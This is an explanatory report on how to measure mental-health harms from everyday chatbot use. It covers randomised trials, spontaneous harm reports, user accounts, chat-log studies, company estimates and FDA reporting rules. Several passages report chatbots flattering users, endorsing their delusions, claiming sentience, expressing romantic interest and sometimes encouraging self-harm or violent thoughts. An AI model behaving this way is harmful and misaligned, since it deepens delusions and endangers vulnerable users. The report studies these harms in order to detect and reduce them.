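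Developers need both simulations and reports from users. Simulations are better for deciding whether a new model is worse than the last one, since they are quick enough to run before release. But they cannot establish how much an unsafe reply matters to a person. A developer who wants to know whether a model that scores lower on emotional reliance makes anyone less dependent has to ask users.

As a middle way, Morrin and colleagues suggest supervised experiments in which consenting people talk to chatbots that differ in settings such as how readily they agree with the user. These could start with low-risk volunteers and mild beliefs. They would not measure injury from a dangerous reply, but they might show whether changes that improve a model's score also affect what people believe and do.

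### Randomised studies of general assistants

A few randomised trials have already measured outcomes in people who use a general assistant. In the best known, from 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or voice for four weeks, on subjects that ranged from personal to practical. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

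People who used ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier and more dependent at the end of the trial, and to spend less time with others. This doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely, because the trial randomly assigned only how participants used ChatGPT, and they chose how much to use it. Lonely people may have talked to it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the results also cannot show whether people would have been better off without one.

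The ChatMind trial included a group without a chatbot, and its results are evidence against ChatGPT causing a large average worsening of depression over three weeks. But participants were told to treat ChatGPT as a therapist, and the trial was too small to provide much evidence about whether a minority was harmed.

To test the effects of everyday use, researchers could recruit people who already talk to an assistant about their feelings and ask a random half to limit this to 20 minutes a day for two months. Asking both groups each week about sleep, loneliness, suicidal thoughts and contact with friends would provide the systematic assessment that the harms standard calls for. Some people would ignore the limit, so the trial would probably underestimate the effect of cutting down. The limit would need an exception for anyone in a crisis.

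Developers could run a larger study more easily. Software companies often give two random samples of users different versions of a product to see which they prefer. If a developer also asked consenting users in both samples the same weekly questions, it could compare the users themselves as well as the replies they received. That comparison would capture all three factors at once and include harms that no judge of transcripts would recognise.

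## Reports of harm from everyday chatbot use

Most people who confide in a general assistant are not in a trial, so nobody checks on them each week. If one of them is harmed, researchers learn of it only if that person, a relative or a doctor reports it, or if the company finds signs of it in its records. Regulators have long relied on such reports for drugs and medical devices, and they know that counts based on them can be misleading.

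### Spontaneous reports and signals

A spontaneous report is an account of a suspected harm that someone submits without a researcher asking for it. The Institute of Medicine, in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), distinguishes passive surveillance, in which a regulator analyses the reports it receives, from active surveillance, in which it looks for harms. Analysing spontaneous reports is passive surveillance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives several hundred thousand such reports about medical devices a year, according to its *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*.

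The purpose of collecting these reports is to find signals, which are patterns that might indicate a new harm and deserve investigation, such as several reports of the same unusual injury with one product. Reports of psychosis or suicide attempts make a weaker signal than the reports about felbamate did, because many such cases among chatbot users will be coincidental. At a hypothetical rate of one first episode of psychosis per 10,000 adults each year, 800 million users would have 80,000 first episodes a year even if the chatbot caused none of them.

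The number of reports alone can't show how often a chatbot harms its users, because calculating a rate requires both the number of people harmed and the number of users. Spontaneous reports cover an unknown fraction of the people harmed and don't show how many people used the product. If chatbot A has 300 reports and 100 million users, and chatbot B has 60 reports and 10 million users, A has five times as many reports but B has twice as many per user. The per-user comparison is also unreliable if a newspaper story about B prompted its users to submit reports. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* adds that reports contain errors and that often nobody has verified that the device caused the event.

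Searching the press for cases is even less reliable. Al-Sibai's *Psychiatrists Warn That Talking to AI Is Leading to Severe Mental Health Issues* describes a search of news articles and academic databases by psychiatrist Allen Frances and student Luciana Ramos. They linked 27 chatbots to harm but did not state how many cases they found. Their list includes both ChatGPT and MindDoc, even though, among people who answered after six months, MindDoc users deteriorated about as often as the control group. Being on the list is therefore very weak evidence about a product's risks.

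### The 185 accounts

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them, collects accounts through a form on its website. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed the accounts submitted between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and accounts with too little detail, they had 95 from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each account, and a third rater settled disagreements.

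| What the account described | Share of the 185 accounts |
|---|---|
| Social isolation | 56.8% |
| Delusions | 55.1% |
| Relationship breakdown | 33.0% |
| Intensive chatbot use | 22.7% |
| Job loss | 16.8% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 5.9% (11 accounts) |
| Recovery | 4.3% (8 accounts) |
| Harm to others | 2.7% (5 accounts) |
| Death by suicide | 2.2% (4 accounts) |

Of the 102 accounts with delusions, 57% involved grandiose beliefs and 34% persecutory ones. In about half, the chatbot reportedly endorsed the person's beliefs. Morrin and colleagues suggest that the excess of grandiose beliefs might reflect sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. But it is difficult to tell from a short account whether someone was deluded. The pairs of raters agreed in only 71% of cases before the third rater stepped in (a score of 0.52 after adjusting for chance agreement).

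The form's questions probably affected some of the percentages. Relatives and friends answered a direct question about whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships, and could tick "isolation" again in a list of harms. Isolation was 54 percentage points more common in their accounts than in first-hand ones. Relatives and friends also answered a question about whether the person had described the AI as conscious, alive or real, which may help explain why belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among the delusions.

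The form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier mental illness. A psychiatric diagnosis appears in 55% of first-hand accounts but 9% of those from relatives and friends, so the overall figure of 32% is probably too low. Morrin and colleagues warn that an outcome missing from an account may still have occurred. They also suggest that the two kinds of account may differ because people in a delusional episode often do not recognise it, and because relatives may write mainly about the most severe cases.

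The timing of the harm may be the most useful signal. In the 86 accounts that gave a date, harm mostly began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its model GPT-4o too sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained the ability to remember earlier conversations. The cluster could also reflect growing use of chatbots, as Morrin and colleagues note, or people remembering recent events better, since the form opened in August. Investigating further would require knowing which model each person was using when the harm began.

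Morrin and colleagues describe their results as "preliminary signal detection". The accounts are retrospective and unverified, and they come from people who set out to report harm. ChatGPT appears in 68% of them, but it is also the most widely used chatbot. Collecting more accounts in the same way would not show how common these harms are, because people who were not harmed have no reason to submit one.

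### The chat logs of 19 people

Chat logs record what a chatbot wrote, which people may misremember. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses logs containing 391,562 messages, obtained from 19 people who reported psychological harm or from their families. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Participants came through a survey, journalists or the Human Line Project. Some may therefore also be among the 185 accounts, so the two studies should not count as independent evidence.

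The researchers developed 28 codes for features of a message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. They then used a Google Gemini model to apply the codes to the logs. The model flagged signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages and claims or hints of sentience in 21.2%. It labeled 15.5% of users' messages delusional. After a user or chatbot message expressing romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages.

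When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The article gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, 17% in one passage and 33.3% in another. The 17% may be a mistake, since the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases.

Delusions appear in all 19 logs because the researchers excluded logs without them. The study also had no comparison group of unharmed users. If chatbots flatter those users just as often, flattery alone cannot explain why these 19 became deluded. The finding about romantic messages is also ambiguous, because declarations of love might keep people talking, or people already absorbed might be more likely to make them.

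Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small, that they had no official diagnoses or data on mental health outcomes, and that their results are correlations. They also warn against using their codes to decide whether a conversation is delusional, since many of the coded behaviours occur in harmless conversations too. Four-fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

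Even so, the logs contain details that a survey would probably not have captured. One participant first used a chatbot for writing stories, and later became convinced that it was an invented character who had become conscious. Evaluators could use that sequence to design a test that spans a whole conversation.

### Why model-labelled counts need manual checks

Two of the researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. Without this check, the count of messages with violent thoughts would have been 62% too high. On another code, for chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, the model's agreement with human raters was 0.08, barely better than chance.

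False alarms matter even more when a company searches for rare problems among all its users. Suppose 700 of a million users show real signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A model detects 90% of them, or 630 people, and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, or 999 people. Only 39% of the 1,629 flagged users show real signs, and the company would report a share of 0.16% when the true share is 0.07%.

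Staff can correct for false alarms by reading a sample of the flagged conversations, but this will not find the 70 people the model missed. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would include, on average, fewer than one of them. Staff could search more efficiently by reading conversations that the model scored just below its threshold, and those of users who may have been missed according to other evidence, such as a complaint.

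### The companies' own figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the following estimates for users active in a given week. The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI's chief executive gave that month.

| Possible sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Implied number |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
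| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding the numbers together would count some people more than once. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* wrongly describes the 560,000 as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. Signs of mania can also appear in a conversation about something else, such as a business plan. Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", which Moore and colleagues cite, is not comparable with these figures because it counts conversations rather than people and includes ordinary requests for advice or company.

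None of these figures measures harm. The 0.15% does not distinguish between someone the chatbot encouraged and a man who was planning suicide before he opened ChatGPT and phoned his brother after the conversation. The figures may also miss a woman who stays up talking to ChatGPT until four every morning if she never mentions anything alarming.

The figures do not measure causation either, because they include no comparison with similar people who don't use the chatbot. If the share rose, the chatbot might be making more people suicidal, or more suicidal people might have come to trust it. New definitions could also change the share, and OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be comparable.

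A weekly share also leaves the yearly share very uncertain. It could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, to 7.8%, if different people did each week.

The estimates still give outsiders a rough idea of how often users are in a risky situation. OpenAI also acknowledges that its system can raise false alarms, comparing it to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

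### Who has to report harm

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that the device "may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury", according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets a five-day limit for some urgent cases. The maker must report even without concluding that the device caused the harm, which is a lower threshold than many relatedness judgements in trials use.

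Whether a chatbot's maker has this duty depends mainly on what the product is for. The Congressional Research Service, in *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), explains how the rules treat wellness products. Its account and the FDA's pages suggest the following position under federal device law. (States and other countries have their own rules.)

| Product | Duty to report harms to the FDA as a device maker |
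|---|---|
| App or chatbot intended to treat depression, regulated as a device | Yes |
| Low-risk wellness app that presents healthy habits as helping with a chronic disease | The FDA generally chooses not to enforce device rules |
| Low-risk wellness app unrelated to any disease | None, because the law does not class it as a device |
| General assistant that its maker does not intend as a treatment | Generally none, for the same reason |

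The first row has had little practical effect on language-model interventions so far. Moen (2026) checked the 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in September 2026 and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition (*Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a page from the maker of a wellness app). The Congressional Research Service says that the FDA's wellness guidance, updated in January 2026, does not specifically address AI products.

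The FDA's advisers discussed generative mental health devices in November 2025. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair began by excluding broadly available AI tools, the ones most people use, from the discussion. For a hypothetical prescription chatbot for depression, the committee wanted clear ways for patients and clinicians to report adverse events, and checks for overuse and for changes in the model's performance. Two public speakers called for a national registry. Another, Diana Zuckerman, doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor products that change so often.

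In August 2026, the FDA asked for public comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices (FDA, 2026). The agency received hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) discusses accepting more uncertainty before a product's release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that this might require new legal powers. The monitoring methods Lenz lists are repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' review of samples and checks for declining performance. All three seem to examine the software more than its users, so they could miss a user who talks to a chatbot until four in the morning.

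### Shared data, donated transcripts and health records

Moore and colleagues want AI companies to share anonymised data on adverse events with independent researchers and public health authorities. They want the data to include borderline cases, in which someone's use looked worrying but no harm came to light, because these might reveal early warning signs. If companies also shared how many people used each version of a model, researchers could compare reports per user before and after an update. The comparison would be better if a random half of users got the update first, since both halves would see the same news stories and have the same ways to complain.

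In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin and four co-authors propose that clinicians start the collection of donated transcripts. Clinicians would send brief reports of episodes to which they suspected a chatbot had contributed, and ask those patients to donate their transcripts. The linked records would cover hospital admissions, detention under mental health law, medication changes and self-harm. Health records already contain some mentions of chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot might have played a harmful role. Searching notes finds people who would never contact a support group, but only if a clinician asked about chatbots or the patient mentioned one.

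The main objection is privacy. A donated transcript may contain the secrets of a husband or friend who never agreed to the donation. If users learn that researchers may read their conversations, some may also stop confiding in a chatbot when they most need to tell someone. Morrin and colleagues reply that researchers should take only the data they need, store names separately and work in secure systems with strict access controls. Asking for consent afterwards, for a single episode, is also much less intrusive than routine access to everyone's conversations.

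The Human Line Project removed identifying details before it passed the 185 accounts to the researchers, who received no contact information. This protected the people who wrote in, but the researchers could not ask follow-up questions or check diagnoses. The Project could have kept the contact details and forwarded questions to anyone who had agreed to receive them.

Consent also affects who ends up in the data. Someone who still believes that a chatbot is a persecuted, conscious being is unlikely to hand its messages to a psychiatrist, and people who have died cannot consent, although families sometimes share their logs. Brief clinical reports avoid part of this problem because they need no transcript. A doctor could record the chatbot and version, roughly how many hours a day the patient used it, what happened and when. These details would be enough to spot a cluster of cases after an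 update, and researchers could then ask those patients for their transcripts.
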